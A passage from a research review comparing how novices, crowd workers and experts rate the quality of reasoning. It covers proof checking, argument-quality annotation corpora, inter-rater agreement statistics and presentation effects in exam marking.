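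The checkers and sweets problems are hard to check for a different reason. Teams had to predict the next move in a real game, and the player's actual move may not be the one that good reasoning would favour. A rater also can't tell from two estimates which is closer to the number of sweets in the jar. Crowd workers scored 52% and 51% on these problems, about what guessing would give, and it isn't clear that training in logic would have helped.

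### The flying-licence problem

In the flying-licence problem, 20% of Group A's 100 members and 60% of Group B's have a licence, and someone picked at random from all 200 has none. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, gives the probability that this person belongs to Group A:

P(A | no licence) = P(no licence | A) × P(A) / P(no licence)

= (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5)

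= 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

The team that wrote out the theorem and got 25% made a single slip. It calculated:

(0.2 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.25

The theorem, the figures and the arithmetic are all correct, but they apply to the 80 people who *have* a licence, 20 of whom are in Group A. A rater could have caught the mistake without any calculation. People without a licence are more common in Group A than in Group B, so the probability that someone without a licence is in Group A must be above one half.

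Raters might prefer the wrong rationale because it is more detailed. It includes an assumption about how the groups were formed, a named theorem, definitions of every term and two probabilities that add up to 100%. The correct rationale is only a few lines long, with "See above" written twice in fields meant for reasons. Familiarity with Bayes' theorem may even have worked against the experts. A logic teacher knows that it is the right tool for the problem but, at a median of 16 seconds per pair, may not have checked what the team put into it.

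Marcoci and colleagues attribute the experts' poor result to the scarcity of correct answers, which left few good rationales to recognise and may have made it harder to tell better reasoning from worse. The scoring may also help explain the result, because most of the scored choices must have been between two wrong answers. Fifteen teams answered, which makes 105 pairs, and if one team was right (7%), its rationale appears in only 14 of them. The study ranked answers to this problem by how close they were to the truth, so two wrong answers could still be scored against each other, and a standard error of 3 points makes sense only if almost all 105 pairs counted.

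In such a pair, the answer nearer the correct one can easily have the worse reasoning. Suppose a team had answered 50% because the person was picked at random from two equal groups. That ignores the evidence, yet 50% is closer to the correct 67% than the Bayesian attempt's 25% is. A rater who preferred the Bayesian attempt would have lost a point, even if they had judged the reasoning correctly. So the experts' 44% is only weak evidence that formal notation misled them.

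### Choosing the reply that answers the argument

A test for schoolchildren shows that raters can struggle even when the topic is familiar and needs no calculation. Goldstein, Crowell and Kuhn (2009), in *What Constitutes Skilled Argumentation and How Does it Develop?*, had pupils argue online with an imaginary friend called Lee. Lee makes a claim, the pupil picks the stronger of two replies, and Lee responds to that reply. The pupil makes three such choices on each of three topics: why students fail at school, why released prisoners return to crime, and how much film stars should earn.

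One reply always attacks what Lee has just said, and the other offers a separate point against Lee's position. In one item, Lee says that former prisoners return to crime because they can't find a good job. The stronger reply is that jails train prisoners for work. The weaker one is that old friends often pressure former prisoners into crime, which may well be true but doesn't rebut Lee's argument. The researchers matched the replies for length, clarity and truth, so pupils couldn't succeed by picking the longer or more believable one.

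| Group | Number | Average score out of 9 | Share scoring 8 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth graders | 92 | 5.66 | 21% |
| Seventh graders after a year of debating | 63 | 6.17 | 24% |
| Doctoral students in psychology | 37 | 7.46 | 54% |

Guessing would give an average of 4.5, and only 2% of people who guessed throughout would score 8 or more. Sixth graders chose the stronger reply 63% of the time and the doctoral students 83%. That 20-point lead is twice the one in the forced-choice study, and the material is simple enough for an eleven-year-old to understand. The lead isn't a clean measure of expertise, because the doctoral students were older and better educated than the children and weren't specialists in argument. The correct answers also come from a theory of good debating, so someone who thinks a strong new point beats a mediocre objection would lose marks.

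In interviews after the test, pupils often talked about whether a reply was true and ignored whether it answered Lee. One girl wrongly chose the reply about old friends because she knew that her father's best friend had been to jail twice. Goldstein and colleagues argue that raters have to set their own opinions aside and look only at how one statement bears on another, which people don't have to do when they argue for their own side.

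Their results on training are consistent with this, since learning to argue well did little to make pupils better raters. The seventh graders had spent a year in a twice-weekly class where they debated social issues with one another. In a separate test of live debating, 35% of the pupils in that class attacked the opponent's argument in more than a third of their turns, compared with 13% of a control group who had whole-class discussions instead. But on the rating test, the seventh graders scored half a point higher than sixth graders, a difference that was not statistically significant.

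### Students and mathematicians check proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at a British university to decide whether each of six short proofs was valid. A camera in the screen recorded where they looked. Three proofs had clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was debatable.

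| Proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake: proof 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Clear mistake: proof 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Clear mistake: proof 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Open to argument: proof 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Open to argument: proof 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Open to argument: proof 5 | 6 | 11 |

The mathematicians rejected the proofs with clear mistakes in all 36 of their verdicts. The students rejected them in 26 of 54 verdicts (48%), no better than chance. The forced-choice study found no gap close to that size.

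Eleven of the 18 students accepted Proof 4, which is meant to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Its second line, "Then n = 3m", assumes what it is supposed to prove. The third line is correct algebra, but the last concludes that m is a multiple of 3, which doesn't follow and isn't what the theorem states. The theorem isn't advanced, the proof is only four lines long, and the students had all completed two semesters of proof-based courses.

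The two groups' total reading times didn't differ significantly, so the mathematicians didn't find the mistakes by reading for longer. Students spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent more time on the words in between, where most of the logic is. They also moved back and forth more between neighbouring lines, as a reader would when working out why one line follows from another.

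Students can reach the correct verdict on a proof without understanding why it is correct. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) summarises an earlier study in which six of 13 mathematics students rejected a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus, but only two had a sound reason. In another study it summarises, eight students judged four proofs at chance level, then improved as the interviewer's questions made them reflect. This suggests that some novices can, when prompted, find faults they would otherwise miss.

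### Where the mathematicians split

The mathematicians all agreed about the proofs with clear mistakes, but they divided 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6 on the three that were open to argument. On each of those three, two mathematicians picked at random would agree less than half the time.

Some of this disagreement is about what a proof can leave unstated. Proof 3 goes directly from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The step is correct, but it relies on the unstated theorem that a prime number which divides a product must divide one of the factors. Weber showed the same proof to eight American mathematicians and told them that a student had written it. All eight noticed the missing theorem and struggled to decide whether the proof was valid, because they didn't know what the student was allowed to take for granted. Five eventually rejected it, with reservations. Weber also found that the mathematicians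 checked proofs differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written them.

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found the same kind of split in a larger sample. The 109 research mathematicians surveyed disagreed substantially about a single proof in undergraduate calculus, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds after reading an objection raised by other mathematicians, so they hadn't simply overlooked a mistake.

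Such disputes seem confined to particular kinds of argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, had 94 mathematicians judge five arguments and found a strong consensus that the conventional proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a proof that relied on a computer and a proof by picture, and they knew that many of their colleagues might disagree with them about these two.

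Mathematicians can also agree closely when they compare proofs instead of passing or failing them. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (2021), Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition by how well each explained it, and found extremely high agreement. This doesn't contradict the splits over validity, because explaining a result differs from proving it. But raters who compare proofs don't have to decide how much detail is enough, the question that divided mathematicians over proof 3.

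Subject experts can also lack the knowledge to judge a hard argument. Weber gave the same eight mathematicians some harder arguments from number theory, a field in which none of them did research. One was a valid proof that had appeared in a mathematics journal. Four mathematicians accepted it, and the other four couldn't tell whether one of its steps was justified. Three of those four gave no verdict, and the fourth called the proof "probably valid" but wanted more time.

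The mathematicians' checking was often informal as well. Across all the arguments, Weber counted 77 statements that a mathematician doubted at first and then accepted, 19 of them on the basis of examples alone. One such statement was about numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A participant tried it on 8, which leaves no remainder, and used the result to see why the claim was true in general. Another participant accepted a general claim about even numbers after trying only 2.

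## How do the groups compare when there is no correct answer to check against?

When a question has no correct answer, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles, researchers compare novices with experts by measuring how well raters agree within each group and between groups. Several teams have done this with the same few hundred posts from debate websites, but their conclusions conflict, mostly because they compared different ratings. Crowd workers looked almost as good as experts in one study, and students looked almost as good in another, but a later comparison put experts well ahead of both.

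### Fifteen dimensions of quality

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, combined theories of good argument from Aristotle onward into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. One is overall quality. Cogency (the argument's logic), effectiveness (its power to persuade) and reasonableness (its contribution to settling the issue) each have narrower dimensions under them. Dimensions are "local" if they concern the argument alone and "global" if they concern its place in the wider debate.

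The table lists all 15, with the scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high) that three experts gave one argument for banning plastic water bottles. The argument's writer says that the bottles pollute the land, contain only filtered tap water and earn profits for big companies, but concedes that they are useful in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina.

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
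|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Are the premises acceptable, relevant and sufficient? | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Local acceptability | Are the premises worth believing? | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Local relevance | Do they bear on the conclusion? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Local sufficiency | Are they enough to draw the conclusion? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | Does the argument persuade its audience? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Credibility | Does it make the author believable? | 3 | 2 | 2 |
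| Emotional appeal | Does it stir emotions that make the audience more open to it? | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity | Is the language clear and to the point? | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Appropriateness | Does the style suit the issue? | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Arrangement | Do the parts come in the right order? | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reasonableness | Does it help resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept? | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Global acceptability | Would the audience accept the argument and the way it is put? | 3 | 2 | 3 |
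| Global relevance | Does it help people reach a conclusion on the issue? | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Global sufficiency | Does it rebut the counterarguments one would expect? | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Overall quality | How good is it altogether? | 3 | 2 | 3 |

On effectiveness, the three experts used all three scores. But much of the disagreement looks like a difference in strictness. Expert B's score is one point below expert A's on 11 of the 15 dimensions and never above it. Alpha counts this gap as disagreement, even though A and B may have noticed the same strengths and weaknesses.

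The experts' terms are academic, but people with no training raise many of the same points. In their crowd study, Wachsmuth and colleagues compared the experts' scores with the reasons crowd workers gave, without guidelines, for finding one argument more convincing than another. Complaints that an argument was abusive matched the experts' scores for global acceptability, with a perfect rank correlation over 34 pairs. Complaints that an argument was nonsense or confusing had a correlation of 0.94 with reasonableness. But some dimensions were hard to tell apart, since complaints that an argument was off topic correlated at 0.95 with both local and global relevance.

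The experts also had trouble keeping the dimensions separate. Their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, so they usually found an argument persuasive if they found it logical. Overall quality correlated with reasonableness at 0.86. An argument's fifteen scores therefore contain much less information than fifteen independent scores would.

### Three experts and 102 crowd workers

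The Dagstuhl corpus, named after the German research seminar where the project began, contains arguments from both sides of 16 issues. Before rating it, seven of the paper's authors tried the taxonomy on 20 online comments. Their alpha was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension, so they discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines. Three of them, chosen because they were available, then rated 320 texts. All three considered 304 of them arguments.

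The published alphas range from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. But each covers only the two experts who agreed most on that dimension, so it overstates how well all three agreed. For overall quality, the alpha for all three is 0.44.

At least two of the three experts gave the same score to between 87.5% and 98% of the arguments, depending on the dimension. The paper cites this in favour of the ratings, but a three-point scale makes such majorities easy to reach. Three people choosing scores at random would produce one most of the time:

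chance that at least two of three scores match = 1 − (3 × 2 × 1) / (3 × 3 × 3) = 1 − 6/27 = 78%

All three experts gave the same score to between 17% and 45% of the arguments. Random scoring would give 11%, but chance agreement would be higher on dimensions where most arguments got the same score.

Wachsmuth and colleagues paid 102 crowd workers 10 cents a rating to score the same 304 arguments as the three experts, on the same scale. Each argument got ten crowd ratings. The researchers averaged these ten, averaged the three experts' scores, and computed alpha between the two sets of averages.

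| Dimension | Alpha between crowd average and expert average |
|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.54 |
| Global acceptability | 0.54 |
| Arrangement | 0.53 |
| Overall quality | 0.43 |
| Reasonableness | 0.33 |
| Cogency | 0.27 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.18 |
| Effectiveness | 0.13 |
| Global sufficiency | −0.17 |

Ten of the 15 figures are above 0.40, including some that the table leaves out. The crowd came closest to the experts on tone, order and whether people would accept the argument. It did much worse on whether the reasons were enough to support the conclusion, which matters most for rating reasoning. Experts can agree on sufficiency, so the crowd's weaker result must have some other cause. The best pair of experts had an alpha of 0.44 for local sufficiency and only 0.36 for appropriateness.

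A negative alpha, like the one for global sufficiency, means that the two sets of scores differed more than randomly matched scores would. This can happen when one group scores everything higher than the other. Suppose experts give two arguments averages of 1.0 and 1.4, and crowd workers give them 2.0 and 2.4. Both groups prefer the second argument by the same margin. But the observed disagreement is 1.0 (the one-point difference, squared) and the average squared difference across all pairs of the four scores is 0.773, so alpha is 1 − 1.0/0.773, or −0.29.

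Something like this may have happened with global sufficiency. Few writers of debate posts answer any counterarguments, so the experts, by majority vote, gave 231 of the 304 arguments the lowest score and only one the highest, so the crowd had little room to be stricter. Some workers may also not have understood the question. Crowd workers chose "cannot judge" for about 4% of all ratings, most often on this dimension, while the experts chose it once in more than 14,000 ratings.

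Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that crowd workers did the task "almost as well as the experts". They also thought the guidelines should be simpler or stricter because agreement was generally limited.

### Why the conclusions conflict

That conclusion relies on an uneven comparison. The crowd's figures are for averaged ratings, while the experts' are for two individuals.

In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), including Wachsmuth, instead compared individual ratings of the same arguments. Agreement (alpha) on overall quality was 0.44 among the experts and 0.14 among the crowd workers. The crowd workers agreed slightly less on cogency (0.10), effectiveness (0.11) and reasonableness (0.11). By this measure, two crowd workers who read the same debate post agreed only a little more than they would by chance.

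Romberg and colleagues also included a group of students, whose alpha for overall quality was 0.23. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had collected the students' ratings for *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, which compared human ratings with ratings by language models. They gave ten arguments to each of 108 undergraduates with no experience of the field. They reported an alpha of 0.37 for the students over all 15 dimensions, close to the experts' 0.40.

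The students had easier instructions. The experts' definition of local acceptability was based on whether one has reason to disbelieve the premises. The students' version was "The reasons are individually believable: they could be true." Students also saw a plain conclusion, such as "TV is not better than books", while the experts had to work it out from the issue and the side the writer took.

Students appeared to agree with each other more than experts did on most dimensions, but the researchers acknowledged that this might be because of how they selected the student ratings. Some students didn't finish and some rated the wrong arguments, so only 248 arguments had three or more ratings. For the 163 that had more than three, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best.

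Selection of this kind can greatly increase agreement. If three people score an argument at random on a three-point scale, all three match 11% of the time. With five people, at least three match 63% of the time, and with seven, at least three always match. The effect in the study was probably smaller, especially if the researchers kept the same three students for all 15 dimensions of an argument. It still appears substantial for overall quality, where students had an alpha of 0.41 after selection, compared with 0.23 when Romberg and colleagues included every student. The experts' alpha was 0.44 in both papers.

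| Who is compared, on overall quality | Ratings used | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | The best-agreeing pair | 0.51 |
| Experts with one another | All three | 0.44 |
| Crowd workers with experts | Average of ten against average of three | 0.43 |
| Students with one another | The three that agreed best, where there were more | 0.41 |
| Students with one another | All individual ratings | 0.23 |
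| Crowd workers with one another | All individual ratings | 0.14 |

All six figures come from the same collection of arguments. The second row and the last two give the fairest comparison of single raters, and in that comparison the experts are clearly ahead. The third row is instead about whether a panel of crowd workers can replace a panel of experts.

The experts had the higher summary figure (0.40, against 0.37 for the selected students), but the students had the higher alpha on ten of the 15 dimensions and the experts on only four. Averaged across the dimensions, alpha was 0.36 for the students and 0.30 for the experts. The experts come out ahead in the summary probably because it pools all the dimensions. Pooling gives raters credit for agreeing that some dimensions, such as global sufficiency, generally deserve low scores, even if they disagree about which arguments deserve them.

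The students' ratings are also hard to interpret because they were almost unrelated to the other groups' ratings. When Romberg and colleagues plotted the groups' average scores for overall quality against each other, the crowd's averages followed the same general trend as the experts', but the students' averages were effectively random relative to both. It would be strange for students to agree with one another more than crowd workers do, yet hardly at all with either other group. Some students had rated the wrong arguments, so a mix-up in the data could have caused this. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found an alpha of 0.25 between students and experts after selection, which is low but better than chance.

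### Different arguments and simpler guidelines

A second collection suggests that the experts' lead on the Dagstuhl corpus was unusually large. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) presents GAQCorpus, a set of 5,285 posts from debate forums, question-and-answer sites and restaurant reviews. The experts were fluent or native English speakers with advanced degrees in linguistics, who trained on the guidelines. The crowd was 24 paid contributors.

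Ng and colleagues responded to the call for a simpler task by asking raters for only four scores, for cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality. They turned the 11 narrower dimensions into plain questions, such as "Did the author present their argument in an order that makes sense?", which raters read on the screen but did not have to answer. They also reworded the definitions and added examples. Their experts found the steps on a three-point scale too large, so the researchers moved to a five-point scale.

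They tested the new guidelines on 200 arguments from the Dagstuhl corpus, using the earlier three-point scale so that the scores would be comparable. As before, ten crowd workers rated each argument, and alpha measured the agreement between their average rating and the original experts' average.

| Dimension | Original guidelines | Simplified guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Effectiveness | 0.13 | 0.48 |
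| Reasonableness | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The first column uses the figures from the original crowd study. Ng and colleagues give the older results as 0.38 for effectiveness and 0.13 for reasonableness, apparently copied from the wrong cells. With the right figures, the improvement is much larger than they reported for effectiveness and smaller for reasonableness.

The gains are large, but simpler wording may not explain all of them. The new study had different workers, who gave four scores for each argument instead of 15, so they had less chance to get bored or careless. Simple questions also don't guarantee agreement. Ng and colleagues mention an earlier project that asked raters only whether they would recommend an argument to a friend for use in a speech, and the average kappa was 0.12.

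Romberg and colleagues compared individual ratings of 538 GAQCorpus arguments that both groups had scored. For overall quality, alpha was 0.25 among experts and 0.17 among crowd workers. This gap of 0.08 is smaller than the 0.30 gap on the Dagstuhl corpus, mainly because the experts agreed less on GAQCorpus. The crowd's alpha was only 0.03 higher than on Dagstuhl.

Several differences could explain the experts' lower figure. A five-point scale offers more ways to differ, and the posts were 70 to 200 words long, while many in the Dagstuhl corpus are a single sentence. The Dagstuhl experts had also helped to devise the taxonomy and had talked through their disagreements before they started, while the crowd workers had only the written guidelines. The linguists trained on the scheme too, but they hadn't invented it, so their 0.25 may be a better guide to how well experts in general would agree.

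Agreement between experts and crowd workers also varied with the kind of text. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, compared the average expert score with the average crowd score in each part of GAQCorpus. For overall quality, alpha was 0.53 on question-and-answer posts, 0.33 on restaurant reviews and 0.19 on debate posts. In pilot rounds, the experts' agreement with one another hardly varied, at 0.29, 0.34 and 0.33 respectively. So experts didn't find debate posts unusually hard to agree on, but crowd workers judged them differently from experts. Inexperience may have contributed, because both groups rated the debate posts first. Romberg and colleagues analysed 538 arguments, which is also the number of debate posts that both groups rated, so their comparison probably covers only debate posts, where the groups differed most.

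Crowd workers also distinguished less than experts between the dimensions of an argument's quality. On debate posts, the crowd's average scores for the four dimensions correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.96, and the experts' correlations were lower. A crowd worker who liked a post tended to score it high on everything. Ng and colleagues conclude that experts are more discerning. This may not matter much to someone who wants one score per argument, but a writer who wants to know whether the logic or the style needs work would learn little from the crowd's scores.

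### Error or a difference of opinion?

All these comparisons assume that more agreement among raters is better. That makes sense if raters disagree because they misread arguments, misunderstand the guidelines or click without thinking. In that case, the remedy is to train raters, drop the careless ones or average their scores.

Romberg and colleagues think that much of the disagreement is legitimate, because people with different values and experiences can reasonably differ about what makes an argument good. The taxonomy partly allows for this, because its definitions of effectiveness, emotional appeal, reasonableness and global acceptability all refer to the "target audience". Two raters who imagine different audiences can therefore give different scores and both be right. If the disagreement is legitimate, training raters until they agree would destroy information, and an average could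 represent nobody's opinion. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 collections of rated arguments, and only 24 made the individual ratings available. In three, the researchers had excluded raters for being inconsistent with the other raters.

Romberg and colleagues' best evidence comes from the three Dagstuhl experts, who knew the definitions as well as anyone could but reached an alpha of only 0.44 for overall quality. Ignorance of the guidelines can't explain such low agreement. Careless mistakes could, since each expert made more than 4,500 judgments, and so could vague definitions or differences in strictness. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to separate errors from differences in view.

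If audiences were the main cause of disagreement, raters should disagree most on the dimensions that mention them. The evidence is mixed. Among the three Dagstuhl experts, emotional appeal has one of the lowest alphas, at 0.21, but reasonableness, which also mentions the audience, has the highest, at 0.45. Local sufficiency, a question about logic, has only 0.27.

There is better evidence that experts and crowd workers differ as groups. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an alpha of 0.14 for a single crowd worker implies about 0.62 for the average of ten, and 0.44 for a single expert implies about 0.70 for the average of three. If both averages measured the same thing apart from random error, the agreement between them should be roughly:

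√(0.62 × 0.70) = 0.66

The crowd study found 0.43. The calculation is rough, but the shortfall suggests that the groups used different criteria or that one was stricter, though it doesn't show whose criteria were better. Researchers often treat the experts' scores as the standard, and Ng and colleagues call them "gold" ratings, in quotation marks. Some of the annotation managers interviewed in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) also check raters against gold labels. For everyday arguments, the gold labels are themselves opinions, so a crowd worker's agreement with them shows only how closely that person thinks like the experts.

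A post from GAQCorpus shows how hard it can be to tell an error from an opinion. It appears under the claim that a government has the right to censor speech. The writer says their own government doesn't allow free speech, "so I have to argue for this side". They go on to say that free speech is bad because people might challenge "Our Leader", and that there would be no need for firing squads if everyone just agreed with him. Three of the linguists scored the post's effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 on a five-point scale.

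According to Lauscher and colleagues, one linguist gave the post a 1 without noticing any irony, and another gave it a 5 because they thought the irony made it highly effective. They conclude that several readings may be valid. That seems too generous to the reading that missed the irony, since the firing squads make it fairly plain. But a rater who saw the irony could still give the post a 1, because it is a terrible defence of the claim it appears under. The scores depend on which position the post is supposed to support, and clearer instructions could specify that.

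Other disagreements were about what should count toward the rating. Some of the linguists marked arguments down for being about trivial topics, such as whether Batman is better than Superman, while others marked them up because a serious argument on a silly topic is hard to write. Neither group had misread the arguments. The researchers could have raised agreement by choosing one policy, but that wouldn't have shown that the policy was right.

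Raters can also differ consistently without having different ideas of quality. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven trained students marked where argumentative texts told a story. The researchers sorted them into two groups by how well they agreed, and kappa within the groups was 0.50 and 0.61. The students also kept the same order from strictest to most lenient across the whole dataset. *ARGUS* treats this as a meaningful difference in perspective rather than random error. The pattern surely isn't random, but sorting people by agreement tends to raise agreement within the groups, and a strict rater may simply want clearer evidence before calling something a story. Expert B, who scored the water-bottle argument a point lower than expert A on nearly everything, may have been strict in the same way.

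Individual habits matter most when there are only a few raters. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches of texts, even though the task and guidelines were the same. It depended mainly on who had rated the batch. There were only three Dagstuhl experts, so another three might have produced quite a different figure.

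In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) looked at the three experts separately. For overall quality, one expert was on average 0.14 points away from the majority score, and the other two were 0.26 and 0.27 points away. A simple statistical model using only text features such as length and pronouns came closer to the majority than one of the experts did on five of the 15 dimensions. The model also predicted some experts' scores much better than others'. Wachsmuth and Werner note that the more predictable experts may be more reliable or just more influenced by surface features, and they question whether the average of all three experts' scores is the right target.

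Asking raters for their reasons is one way to separate errors from opinions. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 items for whether one statement follows from another, and explained each label. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A rater who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably made a mistake. An explanation that the other raters accept is probably a fair alternative, even if they chose a different label. The same procedure could work for ratings of arguments. The linguist who gave the free-speech post a 1 could read a colleague's note that the post was ironic, then withdraw or defend the score.

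## What do raters respond to besides the reasoning?

Asking raters for their reasons reveals only the influences they know about. Someone who prefers an argument because it is long, tidy or on their side may believe it is better reasoned. To find such influences, researchers have looked for features of a text that predict raters' choices and run experiments that change one feature at a time. They have also asked people their opinions on an issue before showing them arguments about it.

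### Predicting choices from the words alone

Marcoci and colleagues used software to give 121 scores to each of the 148 rationales that both groups had rated in the forced-choice study. Most of the scores came from a program that counts words in categories such as emotion, money or memory. Three measured "integrative complexity", or how far a text weighs competing views ("however") or adds reasons for one view ("in addition"). Another, from research on political forecasting, measured comparison language, such as references to past cases ("last"), averages, and statements that one thing is more or less than another ("than").

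Word count alone correlated with the accuracy of a rationale's answer at 0.27 (7% of the variation in accuracy), compared with 0.41 for experts' choices (17%) and 0.34 for crowd workers' choices (12%). Length was therefore a weak sign of an accurate answer, but a rater who always picked the longer rationale would still have done better than chance.

To find out which features predicted raters' choices, the researchers used a regression method called LASSO. An ordinary regression gives every measure a weight, and with 121 measures and only 148 rationales it could fit almost any pattern, including coincidences. LASSO adds a penalty for using weights at all. It looks for the weights w that minimise:

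prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₂₁|)

A larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero, so only the most useful measures remain. The method sets λ by testing predictions on rationales left out of the fitting.

| What the model predicted | Measures with a weight above or below zero |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers' choices | Comparison language, elaboration |
| Experts' choices | Comparison language, elaboration, integrative complexity, pronouns, and words about memory, feeling, motion and negative emotion |
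| Accuracy of the answer | Comparison language, conjunctions, "we", internet slang, and words about emotion, feeling, money and ethnicity |

Comparison language appears in all three rows, so on these problems it was associated with better answers as well as with raters' preferences. Rationales with more words like "feels" won slightly less often with experts, perhaps because such words suggest a guess, but it is hard to see why experts would care about words for motion.

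Word count had a weight of zero in all three models, but raters may still have responded to length. Word count correlated at 0.72 with comparison language, and LASSO tends to keep only one of two measures that overlap this much.

The models did fairly well on new rationales for problems that were already in their training data. Their predictions correlated at more than 0.5 with how often raters chose each rationale, even though the models had no information about which answers were right. They did worse when the researchers trained them on some of the nine problems and tested them on the rest. In that test, they had difficulty matching word count as a predictor of accuracy. The model trained on accuracy did worst, probably because it had learned words that mattered only in particular problems.

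Crowd workers' choices were also easier to predict on new problems than experts' were. Perhaps experts paid more attention to the content of each problem, so their preferences on one problem were less useful for predicting their preferences on another. But a model with eight features is also more likely than one with two to fit coincidences in its data, and the published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

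### Changing one feature at a time

A correlation can't show whether raters like length itself or the reasoning that often comes with it. *The paradox of argument strength* varied the amount of argument directly. Participants read one strong argument for a proposal, three weak ones, or all four. In one experiment the weak arguments added to the effect of the strong one, but in the next they diluted it. The researchers suspect the results differed because the weak arguments were closer in strength to the strong one in the first experiment (0.78 points below it) than in the second (1.31 points below). So padding an argument can backfire if readers notice the additions are poor.

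Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, tested whether four features of presentation affect how experienced examiners rank students' work. They took 40 answer booklets from a school physical education exam, ten for each feature, and had volunteers copy them out by hand. One version of each booklet kept the feature and another changed it. Ten examiners, who didn't know about the changes, then ranked booklets in packs of four. No examiner saw both versions of the same booklet. Under the mark scheme, none of the changes should have affected a booklet's mark.

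| Change to the booklet | Average effect, in marks out of 60 | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Removing crossings-out and stray text | +1.0 | −6 to +8 |
| Making the handwriting easier to read | +4.7 | 0 to +9 |
| Correcting spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.3 | −2 to +5 |
| Replacing wrong answers with blanks | −5.2 | −10 to −1 |

The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, are wide because there were only ten booklets per feature. Only the effect of blanks was statistically significant, though the effect of handwriting was close. Chambers and Cunningham call the spelling result, together with earlier studies, strong evidence that spelling doesn't affect such judgments. But their own data don't rule out a spelling effect as large as the one they found for handwriting.

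Examiners may have had understandable reasons for both of the larger effects. One struggled to read a booklet, saying, "I can't read that. I think it might say hamstrings." A wrong answer, unlike a blank, shows that the pupil tried and may contain some relevant knowledge, although the mark scheme gives both zero. Examiners would follow the scheme in ordinary marking, but when they rank booklets holistically, nobody can see how much each blank counted.

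### Clear structure in a law exam

Law exams are closer to the kind of reasoning people usually want rated, and here too experts seem to have rewarded presentation. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) studied 107 exam papers from two courses at a Norwegian university, 48 in tax law and 59 in climate law. Each paper already had an official grade from a single examiner. Nine experienced examiners then each made 90 choices between two papers from their own course. Software turned their choices into a ranking, and the course coordinators divided the ranking into grades.

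The rankings were consistent, with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than 90% of papers in each course got their official grade or one next to it, but fewer than half got the official grade itself.

The two grades differed by at least two steps for six papers. A coordinator and an independent examiner regraded these without looking at either earlier grade. Three of the six had risen from a C or D to an A, and both regraders, working separately, gave each of the three a C or D. They said one had a very clear, almost schematic structure but superficial and inconsistent legal reasoning, and that its best parts came at the beginning.

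The other three papers had dropped two grades, and the reviewers found them dense, indirect or disjointed. But the reviewers' own grades for these papers mostly fell between the two earlier grades. So the evidence that comparisons overrated well-presented papers is stronger than the evidence that they underrated badly presented ones.

The independent examiner also looked for patterns among the papers that had moved by one grade.

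| | Rose one grade (26 papers) | Fell one grade (25 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, fluent style | 13 good, 9 neutral, 4 poor | 0 good, 8 neutral, 17 poor |
| Structure | 16 good | 15 poor |

This pattern comes from one person's impressions, and there are no comparable figures for papers whose grade stayed the same. Clear structure is part of good legal writing, so rewarding it isn't always a mistake. It distracts when it hides weak analysis, as it apparently did in the three papers that rose to an A.

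Many of the climate law examiners said that presentation had influenced them more than they intended, and speed probably contributed. Two of them typically took 18 to 24 seconds per comparison, although each paper was 1,000 to 3,000 words long, and some examiners admitted reading only parts of papers. The examiners also knew that their choices wouldn't affect any student's grade, so they may have taken less care than in a real exam.

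### Does a rater's background change what they look for?

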